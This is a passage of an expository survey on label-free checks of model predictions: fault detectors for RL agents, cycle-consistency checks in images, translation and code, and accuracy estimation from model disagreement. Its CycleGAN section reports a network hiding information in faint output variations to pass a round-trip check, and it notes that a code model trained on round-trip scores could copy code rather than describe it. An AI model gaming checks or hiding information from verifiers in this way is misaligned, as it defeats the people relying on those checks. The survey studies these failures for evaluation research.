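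They considered nine kinds of fault, each starting a third of the way through a run. Before looking at any detector's results, they checked how much each fault changed the data, and excluded combinations whose effects they could not control. Only four faults qualified in all six environments, and the main comparison used these at five levels of severity. One added noise to the sensor readings, and another randomly set some readings to zero. A third abruptly shifted the readings and increased their spread. The fourth was a stuck actuator, which made the agent keep repeating an earlier action or part of one.

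Researchers often compare a detector's scores before and after a fault begins in the same run. This is misleading if scores drift upwards in normal runs, for instance because a model's errors grow as the lander approaches the ground. Mittag and colleagues instead paired every faulty run with a fault-free run that used the same random seed. They compared the two runs' scores at step 300, so ordinary drift affected both.

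To show the problem with the older evaluation, they took clean runs and labelled the last two thirds as faulty. Eight of the 15 detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, appeared to detect these imaginary faults. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, their earlier benchmark paper, the worst-affected detector was one that measures how fast neighbouring trajectories move apart. It had an AUROC of 0.812 on clean runs of the lunar lander. With real faults, its average AUROC fell from 0.901 under the older evaluation to 0.539 with clean twins, while PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

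The AUROCs from Haider and colleagues in the discussion of ensembles were also calculated by comparing steps before and after a change in the same run, so drift may have affected them. The choice of evaluation can change a conclusion as well as a score. In a pilot test with one agent and the older evaluation, giving the models the action seemed to improve the AUROC by 0.09. With ten agents per environment and clean twins, the improvement was 0.010.

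### A forward model was enough

ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the 15 detectors. The table compares it with a version that ignores actions and with three detectors that have no backward model. PEDM uses the smallest error among an ensemble's sampled predictions, and the forward residual is the error of a single model. The false-alarm column gives the share of clean steps that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay is measured at a separate threshold that flags about 5% of clean steps.

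| Detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Forward residual | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |

ACTI's advantage over PEDM was largest for mild faults. At the lowest severity, ACTI reached 0.923 and PEDM reached 0.827, but at the highest levels the gap was only 0.01 to 0.02. ACTI also scored transitions about 127 times faster.

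The results in this table do not show that running time backwards helps, because a version without it, ACTI-Forward, did at least as well. Mittag and colleagues had planned this comparison before seeing any results. ACTI-Forward uses only the forward likelihood, with the same network size, calibration and smoothing as ACTI. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher, which was not statistically significant. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most faults and most of its alarms are real, was higher by 0.004, a small but statistically significant difference. It also raised the alarm 2.2 steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend ACTI-Forward over their original method.

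They caution that this does not prove the two detectors equivalent. But the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC (ACTI minus ACTI-Forward) was −0.004 to 0.001, so any benefit of the contrast in these tests was probably tiny. A version that used only the backward likelihood also came within 0.001 of ACTI, so each model alone seems to have detected about as much as the two together.

Mittag and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Calibrating each step against normal runs may already remove the shared difficulty that the contrast was supposed to cancel. The two models' errors may also be correlated, because both models learn from the same transitions and receive the same action. That seems especially likely when the state changes little from one step to the next, because predicting the change and predicting its reversal are then almost the same task.

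Simpler changes produced the improvements. At the middle severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using each step alone raised the AUROC by 0.040, to 0.969, but delayed the alarm by about four steps. Using a separate normal value for each step, instead of one for the whole run, added 0.009 and made the alarm 16 steps earlier. Across all severities, giving the models the action added 0.010 and made the alarm about six steps earlier. The gain from actions may have been small because the agents nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so the state already contained most of that information.

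ACTI's lead over the other detectors may come partly from smoothing and calibration. The plain forward residual, which scores each step on its own, trailed ACTI by 0.047, close to what smoothing and calibration added at the middle severity. PEDM also scores each step on its own, so smoothing might have closed much of its gap too. The table is therefore not good evidence that an ensemble makes worse predictions than ACTI's models.

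### More signals can make a detector worse

Mittag and colleagues also tried combining ACTI with a measure of how unusual each state and action were. The combination had nearly the same AUROC, 0.957, and took almost five steps longer to raise the alarm.

*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) found a larger loss on a simpler robot task, PushT, in which a circular tool pushes a T-shaped block. The models received only the tool's recorded position and the position it was told to move to. The test set had 700 unaltered recordings of 3.2 seconds each and 5,250 altered ones. Six kinds of edit changed either the positions or the commands but not both, for example by delaying the movement or reversing the order of several commands.

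The plain transition residual scored best, with an AUROC of 0.982. It is the largest difference between a recorded next position and the average prediction of five forward models. Dividing the residual by the ensemble's spread lowered the AUROC to 0.972. Taking the largest of three signals (the scaled residual, how unusual the movement was and how unusual the commands were) gave 0.957. The movement signal alone gave 0.592.

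A combined score can do worse because an extra signal may raise the score of a normal recording more than that of an altered one. An abrupt but real movement could then rank above a subtle mismatch between command and motion. As Or points out, a robot can still log the extra signals for later diagnosis without letting them trigger the alarm.

The PushT result is only indirect evidence about backward models, since none of the scores used one. The edits also gave the residual an advantage, because changing one part of a recording but not the other creates the kind of mismatch that a forward model detects. The figures come from a single training run and have no confidence intervals.

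### Checks made before the outcome

The strongest result against the backward model is ACTI's comparison with ACTI-Forward, which concerns checks made after the agent has acted. The forward residual is available by then, so a second model can add little. Before the agent acts, a user has to rely on indirect signals, such as CABI's disagreement or the spread of an ensemble.

PushT shows one partial way around this. Some robot models propose a series of actions and the states those actions should lead to. Before the robot moves, a separate forward model can check whether the two match. The residual then measures disagreement between the two models' predictions. Or proposes the scores for this use but tested them on edited recordings of real movement, and the edits may differ from the mistakes a robot model makes.

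CABI lacks a comparison like ACTI-Forward. A backward model takes about as much computation to train and run as a second forward model, so a fair test would compare CABI's disagreement with that of two forward models, measuring both against the true errors of the same predictions. Lyu and colleagues measured how much their filter reduced true error, but compared it with ensemble variance only through the performance of the resulting agents.

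Other faults might also give a different result. Three of the four faults in the ACTI comparison altered sensor readings after the run had finished, and only the stuck actuator changed what happened to the agent. Comparing the two directions seems most likely to help with faults that make motion harder to reverse, such as collisions that suddenly absorb more energy, but the comparison included no faults of this kind. Some faults outside the main comparison were hard for every detector. When observations arrived late, ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68 on both the lunar lander and Breakout, and PEDM did better on the lander, with 0.733. When the pendulum's physics changed for only one of its actions, no detector exceeded 0.65.

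The networks in these tests were small. ACTI's two models had about 15,000 parameters combined in a typical environment, and each predicted a single Gaussian. If the fruit resting against the edge could have come from 15 cm or 5 cm away, such a model tends to predict about 10 cm, which matches neither possibility. A larger model that can represent several possible pasts might make the contrast more useful, although Mittag and colleagues note that the same flexibility would also improve a forward-only detector. Computation is a further obstacle for video world models. Lyu and colleagues name it as the main limitation of CABI, even though its networks have only four layers.

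## Translating there and back: cycle consistency in images, text and code

A backward model has to learn what earlier states look like, but software that tracks an object through a video can run on the same frames in reverse order. Other programs can be checked in a similar way if their output can be mapped back to their input, either by a formula from physics or by another learned model. The check provides stronger evidence when the mapping is a physics formula.

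### Tracking a point forwards and back

*Forward-Backward Error* (Kalal, Mikolajczyk and Matas, 2010) describes one of the simplest versions. A tracker follows a point from one frame through later ones, then starts from the last position it found and follows the point back to the first frame. The score is the distance between the original point and where the tracker ends up. If the point disappears behind a tree, the tracker settles on something else, and following that back usually leads to a different place.

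To test the score, Kalal and colleagues applied known distortions and noise to 100 photographs of natural scenes, so they knew where every point should end up. The tracker placed 65% of the points within 2 pixels of the right position. They accepted a result if the point returned to within 1 pixel of its start. This rule accepted 95% of the correct results, and 96% of the results it accepted were correct. These figures imply that the rule rejected about 93% of the tracker's failures.

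The tracker uses the same algorithm in both directions, so its errors are not independent. The check works because a failing tracker's path is partly random, and two random paths rarely cancel. A systematic error could still pass the check. A tracker that always reported no movement, for example, would return exactly to its start, however far the point had moved. Kalal and colleagues also warn against using the score on trackers that already use the return trip to make their predictions, because the forward and backward paths then agree by definition.

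The return distance can detect failures that other checks miss. Kalal and colleagues built a tracker for whole objects that discards the worst-scoring half of its points. In a 140-frame video of pedestrians, it followed its target for 37 frames when it scored points by return distance alone, for 40 when it scored them by the similarity of the image around each point, and for all 140 when it used both.

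### Restoring an image and blurring it again

A network that sharpens a blurred photograph has to estimate the missing detail, whereas blurring a sharp image is a simple calculation if you know how the camera moved. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems*, repeat this cycle of sharpening and blurring several times and measure how much the images change.

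Let x be the blurred photograph and y the true sharp image. The network's first restoration is y₀ = y + ε₀, where ε₀ is its error. A formula blurs y₀ to produce x₁, the network restores x₁ to produce y₁, and the process continues for five rounds.

Two assumptions connect these changes to the error. First, the network must recover y perfectly from a noise-free blurred copy of it. Second, one round of blurring and restoring must multiply the distance between two similar images by at most L. Under these assumptions, y₁ is at most L‖ε₀‖ away from y, while y₀ is exactly ‖ε₀‖ away. It follows that

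(1 − L)‖ε₀‖ ≤ ‖y₁ − y₀‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖ε₀‖

If L is 0.5 and the first round changes the image by 6 units, the original error must be between 4 and 12 units.

Real networks are not perfect and users rarely know L, so Huang and colleagues fit a curve to the measured changes:

‖yₙ − yₙ₋₁‖ ≈ kⁿε̂ + b

Here ε̂ estimates the uncertainty, b estimates the network's bias, and k describes how fast the changes grow or shrink. They fit a second curve to the changes in the blurred images, leaving out the first change, ‖x₁ − x‖, because noise in the original photograph affects it directly. This first change is the ordinary cycle error. Together with ε̂ and b from each curve, it gives five numbers for every photograph.

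A linear regression can predict the true error from the five numbers. Huang and colleagues fitted one to about 900 noisy images of a single scene, where it explained 97% of the variation in the error. On about 400 images of the same scene with a different kind of noise, it explained 81%. They caution that such a regression may not work for a more varied collection of images.

They also trained a small classifier to decide from the five numbers whether an input was out-of-distribution. Its training examples included clean images and images with Gaussian noise, which slightly changes every pixel. The table compares it with a classifier that used only the cycle error and with ResNet-50, a large network that took the restored image itself as input. None of the three was trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

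| Detector | Gaussian noise: accuracy | Gaussian noise: AUROC | Salt-and-pepper: accuracy | Salt-and-pepper: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers from repeated rounds | 85.0% | 0.917 | 98.0% | 1.000 |
| Cycle error only | 60.0% | 0.682 | 63.5% | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 0.952 | 84.5% | 0.952 |

Repeating the cycle clearly helped with Gaussian noise. With salt-and-pepper noise, the cycle error alone already ranked the images perfectly, so its low accuracy must have come from a badly placed threshold. The comparison with ResNet-50 is uncertain because Huang and colleagues report identical figures for it on both kinds of noise, which may be a mistake. The small classifier took about a second to train, while ResNet-50 took 12 hours.

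They obtained similar results for networks that enlarge small images, where the return path averages blocks of pixels. The classifier again learned only from noisy images, but it could also detect unfamiliar subjects. For a network trained on anime drawings, it flagged 97% of microscope images and 89% of photographs of faces. Its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was 74% for a network trained on microscope images and 81% for one trained on faces.

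A fixed formula has an advantage over a learned return mapping because training cannot adapt it to the network's mistakes. If the formula is right and the restored image, once blurred, differs from the original photograph by more than noise can explain, the restoration must be wrong.

A match proves less, because many sharp images have the same blurred version. If a network invents a convincing face in a smudge, blurring and restoring the image may produce the same face. The error then stays the same in each round, so L is at least 1 and the lower limit above no longer guarantees any visible change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such photorealistic hallucinations.

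### Information hidden in the output

When no formula leads back to the input, developers can train networks for both directions. In *Robustness via Uncertainty-aware Cycle Consistency*, Upadhyay, Chen and Akata (2021) do this for tasks such as converting one type of MRI scan into another. Their method builds on CycleGAN, a popular design that trains two networks to keep the cycle error small. They also train the networks to predict the likely size of the error at each pixel, and report that this uncertainty correlates with the true error.

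In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) discovered how this training can defeat the check. They trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and the other did the reverse. Training rewarded outputs that looked realistic and round trips that recovered the original.

A map omits details such as the colour of a roof, so nobody should be able to recover the exact photograph from it. Yet in one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared intact in the reconstructed photograph, although the map showed only plain grey there. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found faint variations in areas that had looked blank. The first network had learned to store details of the photograph in these variations, and the second had learned to use them.

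Chu and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to the maps before the return trip. Changes of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too small for a person to notice, affected the recovered photograph nearly as much as any amount of noise did. Ordinary JPEG compression of the maps destroyed the recovered photograph. Smoother noise made little difference, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine variations rather than the visible roads and buildings. They could also make almost any map return a photograph of their choice by adding a faint pattern to the map.

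A small cycle error is therefore weak evidence that the visible map is right. The return network could produce a photograph that includes a road even if the map omits it. This is worse than two errors that happen to cancel, because the network can reconstruct the photograph without using most of what a person would see in the map.

One remedy is to filter out the fine variations before the return trip. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) adds such a filter to a CycleGAN for microscope images of cell nuclei. With the filter, the generated images were better training data for a program that outlines the nuclei. A user could apply the same idea as a test by slightly compressing an output before translating it back. If the cycle error rises sharply, the return network was probably relying on hidden information.

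### Translating text out and back

Round-trip translation is convenient because the two texts being compared are in the same language. Someone who reads only English can compare an English original with the version translated back from Kinyarwanda, without a reference translation.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) cites a 2005 paper by Somers, who pointed out that a faithful round trip does not guarantee a faithful translation in between. Early systems could succeed by copying words they failed to translate, since an English word left in English returns unchanged. *M-GATE* also cites a 2010 study in which round-trip quality did correlate with human ratings of one-way translations.

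Recent tests suggest that round-trip translation may be useful for comparing whole language models. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) tested three open-weight models, each with and without extended reasoning. They sent English passages through seven languages, and a language model judged how much of the meaning survived. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with user ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. The corresponding correlations were −0.09 for a set of translated mathematics problems and −0.26 for a test of regional knowledge.

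With six model variants, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. That is a close match, but the sample is small, and the correlation doesn't show that a bad round trip identifies a bad translation of any particular sentence.

Burkert and colleagues ran a larger test with 53 models and 29 languages. They used judges from three AI providers and checked them against professional annotators. Scores were higher for languages that are common on the web, and translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of web text. This makes the score useful for finding languages in which a model is weak.

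They also gave the models difficult sentences and asked whether each one was grammatical. Many models that translated well scored close to guessing. The best reached 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the usual mistake was to accept an ungrammatical sentence. So a model may translate an English sentence into ungrammatical Finnish, fail to detect the error, and translate it back into perfect English. The round trip would test whether the meaning survived but miss the grammatical error, which a Finnish reader would notice.

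### Describing code and writing it again

For code, a computer can often test whether the original and returned versions do the same thing. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) asked a model to describe a piece of code in at most 128 characters. They then deleted the code and asked the same model to write it again from the description. The round trip succeeded if the new code passed the original's tests. They averaged the results over three descriptions of each piece of code.

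Across seven models, the round-trip score had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of problems each model solved in ordinary coding tests, both on HumanEval (short Python problems) and on ARCADE (data analysis). But the score was not an estimate of accuracy. The best model solved 75.6% of the HumanEval problems but completed only 40.2% of the round trips, partly because its short descriptions left out examples that the ordinary test provides.

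A model can also regenerate the code without a useful description, for instance if a function's name makes its purpose obvious. Allamanis and colleagues measured how much the description helps by replacing it with "TODO: Implement." and subtracting the new success rate from the original one. They call the difference the forward lift.

| Model | Round trips completed | Forward lift |
|---|---|---|
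| PaLM 2-S* | 18.3% | 9.8 points |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 3.7 points |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 40.2% | 30.4 points |

The first two models had almost the same round-trip score. However, Gemini Nano 2 completed 15.2% of the trips without a description, about four fifths of its score, so most of its successes are weak evidence that it had described the code correctly. A similar control would be useful elsewhere. For example, a translation program that returns a famous quotation may be recalling it instead of translating.

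Something similar to CycleGAN's hidden information could occur with code. A model could repeat the code instead of describing it as instructed, then copy it back for a perfect score. Allamanis and colleagues consider this unlikely after ordinary training, but say it could arise naturally if developers trained a model to raise its round-trip score.

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) uses a stricter test, which requires the round trip to recover the original exactly rather than an equivalent. Asking the models to reflect on their failures and try again brought little improvement after the first revision, so the failures seem to be more than slips that a model can fix by rechecking its work.

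### From an answer back to the question

A user can check a single answer by hiding a number in the question and asking the model to recover it from the answer. If three boxes of 12 eggs contain 4 broken eggs in total, 32 are intact. Working back from 32, the model should get (32 + 4)/3 = 12 eggs per box. A wrong answer of 29 would give 11 instead.

Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, apply a more general version of cycle consistency to programs. They have a language model write several programs that solve a problem and, separately, several that solve the reversed problem of finding the input from a given output. They then look for pairs that undo each other. Since a reversed problem often requires a different algorithm, the model is less likely to make matching mistakes in both.

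In one example, GPT-4o wrote a correct program only 7% of the time and its most common wrong program 23% of the time, so a vote would choose the wrong one. If we draw two programs at random, the probability that both are correct is 0.07², or 0.5%, and the probability that both have the common mistake is 0.23², or 5.3%. Of the pairs that agree in one of these two ways, only about 8% are correct.

Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the model also solves the reversed problem 7% of the time but makes the matching mistake only 1% of the time. Correct pairs still occur 0.5% of the time, but wrong pairs that match occur only 0.2% of the time. About 68% of the matching pairs are now correct, even though the model is no better at either problem.

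When several inputs give the same output, Dai and colleagues have the reversed program return all of them, or they fix some of the inputs and recover only the others. On two sets of programming problems, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a match raised the probability that the selected program was correct by 16% over other checks, such as tests written by the model. The method could select correct programs even when the model produced them only 7% of the time.

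Some scores that work backwards from an answer are uninformative. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) measured how well a model could reconstruct worked examples from a candidate answer. This score's correlation with correctness was between −0.09 and 0.09 on all seven tasks. A high score seemed to mean that the answer resembled the examples on the surface. This is a weaker check than reversing the problem, because an answer can resemble an example without satisfying the conditions of the question.

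Mathematical answers allow a more direct test of those conditions. *ProgCo* (2025) has a language model write a program that starts from the answer and checks whether that answer satisfies everything in the question. Substituting a number into an equation is an exact calculation, so this part of the return path resembles the blur formula. The model still has to choose the right conditions to check, and it may misread the question the same way twice.

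An answer can also satisfy every condition and still be incomplete. If a question asks for all numbers whose square is 9, the answer 3 passes, but −3 is missing. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the answer against the question first, then the reasoning from beginning to end. If either check fails, the model revises the answer or the check. It accepts an answer only after the same version has passed both checks, but it may return an unapproved one if it runs out of attempts.

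In tests on 170 competition problems with seven versions of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models, BiVerify's average accuracy was 13.5 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method tested. It also did better than either direction alone. These figures are for answers after revision, and the models had tools for exact calculation. The results support using both checks, but they don't measure the share of wrong answers that the backward check caught.

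### Facts a model knows in only one direction

A return check can fail on a correct answer because the model cannot recall the fact in reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) documented this in *The Reversal Curse*. When they asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, it was right 79% of the time. When they gave it the name of each parent it had correctly identified and asked for the famous child, it was right for only 33% of these pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name him when asked about her son. A return check would have raised a false alarm on about two thirds of the correct answers.

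Most language models learn to predict the next word, so a text that mentions the celebrity first teaches them to continue from the celebrity to the parent but gives them little practice in the other direction. Berglund and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained models on invented facts. But the models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt. Round trips for translation and code are less exposed to this problem because the prompt for the return trip contains the translation or description.

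Different training can reduce the effect. Golovneva and colleagues reduced it by also training models on reversed text (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. The model was better than GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a Chinese poem, but worse at supplying the line after it. The number of false alarms therefore depends on the model, and a user can estimate it by trying the return check on facts with known answers.

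### Returning a camera to its first frame

Cycle consistency can be tested with a single video world model if its actions have opposites. After a camera moves forward and turns left, turning right and moving back should restore the original view, although time in the video still runs forwards. Gu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCycle*, use this to measure errors in long generated videos, for which no real recording exists.

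They compare frames along the whole path, not just the first and last. If the camera takes m steps out and m steps back, the frame after i steps, oᵢ, should match the frame i steps before the end, o₂ₘ₋ᵢ. A program tracks points between the two frames and calculates their average displacement d. The training reward is

average over i of exp(−α d(oᵢ, o₂ₘ₋ᵢ))

where α controls how quickly the reward falls as the displacement grows. A second reward compares repeated runs of the same cycle, so the model must also behave consistently later in the video.

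A model that never moved the camera would get a perfect return score. Gu and colleagues therefore also reward the model they are training for following the commands and for image quality, and they vary the length of the cycles so that it cannot memorise when to turn back. They measure the results with a different point-matching program from the one used in training. The table compares the original model, WorldPlay, with the retrained one. The return error is the distance between the first frame and the last, averaged over several kinds of path.

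| Test | Return error before | Return error after | Command score before | Command score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 frames | 0.076 | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.833 |
| 253 frames | 0.092 | 0.038 | 0.695 | 0.878 |
| 381 frames | 0.302 | 0.163 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| 125 frames, combined movements | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.136 | 0.553 |

The last row is the best evidence that the training taught the model something about movement. The retrained model followed commands such as moving forward while turning much more often than the original, which rarely did. On the longest videos, though, the return error fell by 46% while the score for following commands stayed below 0.1. A video can evidently end closer to its starting view even if the camera didn't follow the commands.

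Systematic errors can also cancel. If a model turns the camera 20° whenever the command is 30°, turning left and then right still restores the view. Gu and colleagues include closed paths that don't double back, such as rectangles, which can expose some of these errors. A rectangular path can expose a model that turns 80° at each corner instead of 90°, but not one that makes every side 20% too short, because the smaller rectangle still closes.

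Gu and colleagues did not test whether a particular video's return error predicts how wrong the video is, so its value as a warning is unmeasured. The check also applies only to changes that opposite commands can undo, which excludes deforming an object and many kinds of contact. If a robot's gripper knocks fruit off a table, moving the arm back along the same path does not return the fruit, so a correct video would fail the check.

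## Estimating accuracy on unlabelled data from how often models agree

A return trip checks one prediction at a time, but the hospital with the new scanner wants to know how accurate its classifiers now are over all the new scans. To estimate that from the disagreement rate, it also needs to know something about how often trained networks make the same mistakes.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. When there was no distribution shift, the two networks disagreed on roughly as many new images as either of them got wrong, although the disagreement rate could have been anything from zero to twice the error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported the same pattern in 2020 for networks trained on separate data.

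If there are only two labels, the pattern means that two networks share half of their errors. For example, if each is wrong on 10% of inputs, both are wrong on 5%, so they disagree on 10%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18%.

The match is closer when the training data differ. The table gives averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories.

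| What differs between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Training data and initial weights | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Initial weights only | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order of the training examples only | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Networks that learn from the same photographs share more errors, so their disagreement underestimates the error rate by about 9 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, which is easier and has 10 categories, the gap was about 3 points with the same data and 1 point with different data. Averaging over more pairs of networks also makes the estimate more accurate. In one test on CIFAR-10, the estimate from a single pair was off by 11% of the error rate on average, and the average of four pairs was off by 3%.

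### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

The proof is short for two labels. Take all the scans that a share q of training runs would label "tumour". Two runs chosen at random disagree on such a scan if the first says "tumour" and the second doesn't, or the reverse, so their disagreement rate is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The ensemble is calibrated if a share q of these scans really do show a tumour. A random run misses a real tumour with probability 1 − q and raises a false alarm on a healthy scan with probability q, so its error rate is

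q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The two rates are equal for every q, so they are also equal over all the scans. The true diagnosis behaves like another network's answer.

For example, suppose 80% of the runs predict "tumour" for each scan in a group. Two runs then disagree on 32% of the scans on average. If 80% of the scans show tumours, a single run is also wrong on 32% on average. If only half of them do, a single run is wrong on 50%, but the disagreement rate is still 32%.

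Jiang and colleagues prove the same result for any number of labels, and prove that the gap between the two rates cannot exceed a measure of the ensemble's calibration error. They do not prove that ensembles are calibrated, but they measured groups of 100 networks and found them nearly calibrated.

The equality holds only on average across inputs. On some images the networks disagree more often than they are wrong, on others less often, and the differences roughly cancel.

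### The same test under distribution shift

The proof applies even when the new data differ from the training data, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, trained them further on one style, and tested them on all four.

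| Trained on | Tested on | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Cartoons | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Art | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Art | Cartoons | 32.3% | 25.2% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

They conclude that the equality held approximately for all the shifts except those in the last three rows. But a user without labels wouldn't know which row applied. A disagreement rate of about 25% came with an error rate of 26% in one case and 72% in another. In the second case, the two networks must have given the same wrong answer on at least 47% of the sketches, because they agreed on 75% and each was right on only about 28%.

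The disagreement rate was also lower than the error rate in 11 of the 12 combinations with a shift. A user relying on it would have overestimated the networks' accuracy, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

### Checking calibration takes labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the argument circular. The equality is guaranteed only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires labels, which could be used to count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the objection.

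Assuming calibration carries over from the old data doesn't work either. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds images of the same categories from ImageNet. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, and on both test sets it got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. The guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when a user most wants to know the error rate.

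They also explain the equality more simply. Averaged over many training runs, the disagreement rate is the error rate that a random run would have if the ensemble's probabilities were correct. The equality holds when this estimate of the error is right on average. The estimate reflects total uncertainty, so a high disagreement rate could come from ambiguous images as well as unfamiliar ones.

In Kirsch and Gal's tests, the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a roughly constant offset. Disagreement was therefore informative even where the two rates differed, although the calibration measures don't explain why. To estimate accuracy from disagreement, a user needs a way to find the offset without labels.

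### Agreement-on-the-line

Developers usually have labelled data from before the shift, which can help them estimate accuracy after it. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that if you plot many models' accuracy on old data against their accuracy on new data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Developers could use this line to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data, but fitting it requires labels for the new data.

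Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* how to find the line without labels for the new data. They plotted how often pairs of networks agreed on the old data against how often the same pairs agreed on the new data. When the accuracies lay on a line, so did the agreement rates, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies were scattered, so were the agreement rates.

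The method first converts every percentage with the probit transform, which makes the points fit a line better. The probit of a percentage is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

Suppose the hospital has three classifiers, A, B and C, and measures these agreement rates (the numbers are invented):

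| Pair | Agreement on old scans | Probit | Agreement on new scans | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 84.1% | 1.00 | 69.1% | 0.50 |
| A and C | 88.5% | 1.20 | 74.5% | 0.66 |
| B and C | 91.9% | 1.40 | 79.4% | 0.82 |

The probits fit the line

new = 0.8 × old − 0.3

Classifier A was right on 90% of the hospital's labelled old scans, and the probit of 90% is 1.28. The line maps this to about 0.73, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 77% on the new scans. Baek and colleagues call this version ALine-S.

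Their second version, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair lies from the line. For every pair of models, with all quantities as probits and a for the slope, it sets

average new accuracy = new agreement + a × (average old accuracy − old agreement)

Three models give three equations for three unknown accuracies. With more models there are more equations than unknowns, and the estimates are the accuracies that fit the equations best. If one pair of models agrees less on the new data than the line predicts, the estimates for both models tend to fall.

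Unlike the earlier equality, this method does not require agreement to equal accuracy, so it also works for networks with different architectures. It also does not require several finished networks. Baek and colleagues compared copies saved at different stages of a single training run, and their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on one new data set and 3.6 on another.

### How good the estimates are

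Baek and colleagues tested the method on more than 20 data sets, using at least 150 networks for most of the main ones. The next table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. "Confidence threshold" is a competing method that picks a confidence level so that the share of old inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on those inputs, then uses the share of new inputs above that level as the accuracy estimate. "Plain agreement" uses the agreement rate itself as the estimate.

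| New data | ALine-D | Confidence threshold | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another new collection) | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
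| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The method failed on the data sets in the last two rows. Camelyon17 resembles the hospital's problem, because networks must detect cancer in tissue images from different medical centres. Networks that did equally well on the old images did very differently on the new ones, and a line explained only 26% of the variation in their accuracy. It explained 23% of the variation in agreement, compared with over 97% on the data sets where the method worked. A user can calculate the agreement figure without labels, so a low figure can warn them that the accuracy estimates may be poor.

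This warning is useful but incomplete, because the check can show that the agreement rates form a line but not that accuracy follows the same line. On CIFAR-10.2, a line explained 99.6% of the variation in agreement, so the check would have given no warning, but the accuracy estimates were still off by almost 4 points. The slope was 0.84 for the agreement line and 0.77 for the accuracy line.

### Why a line appears

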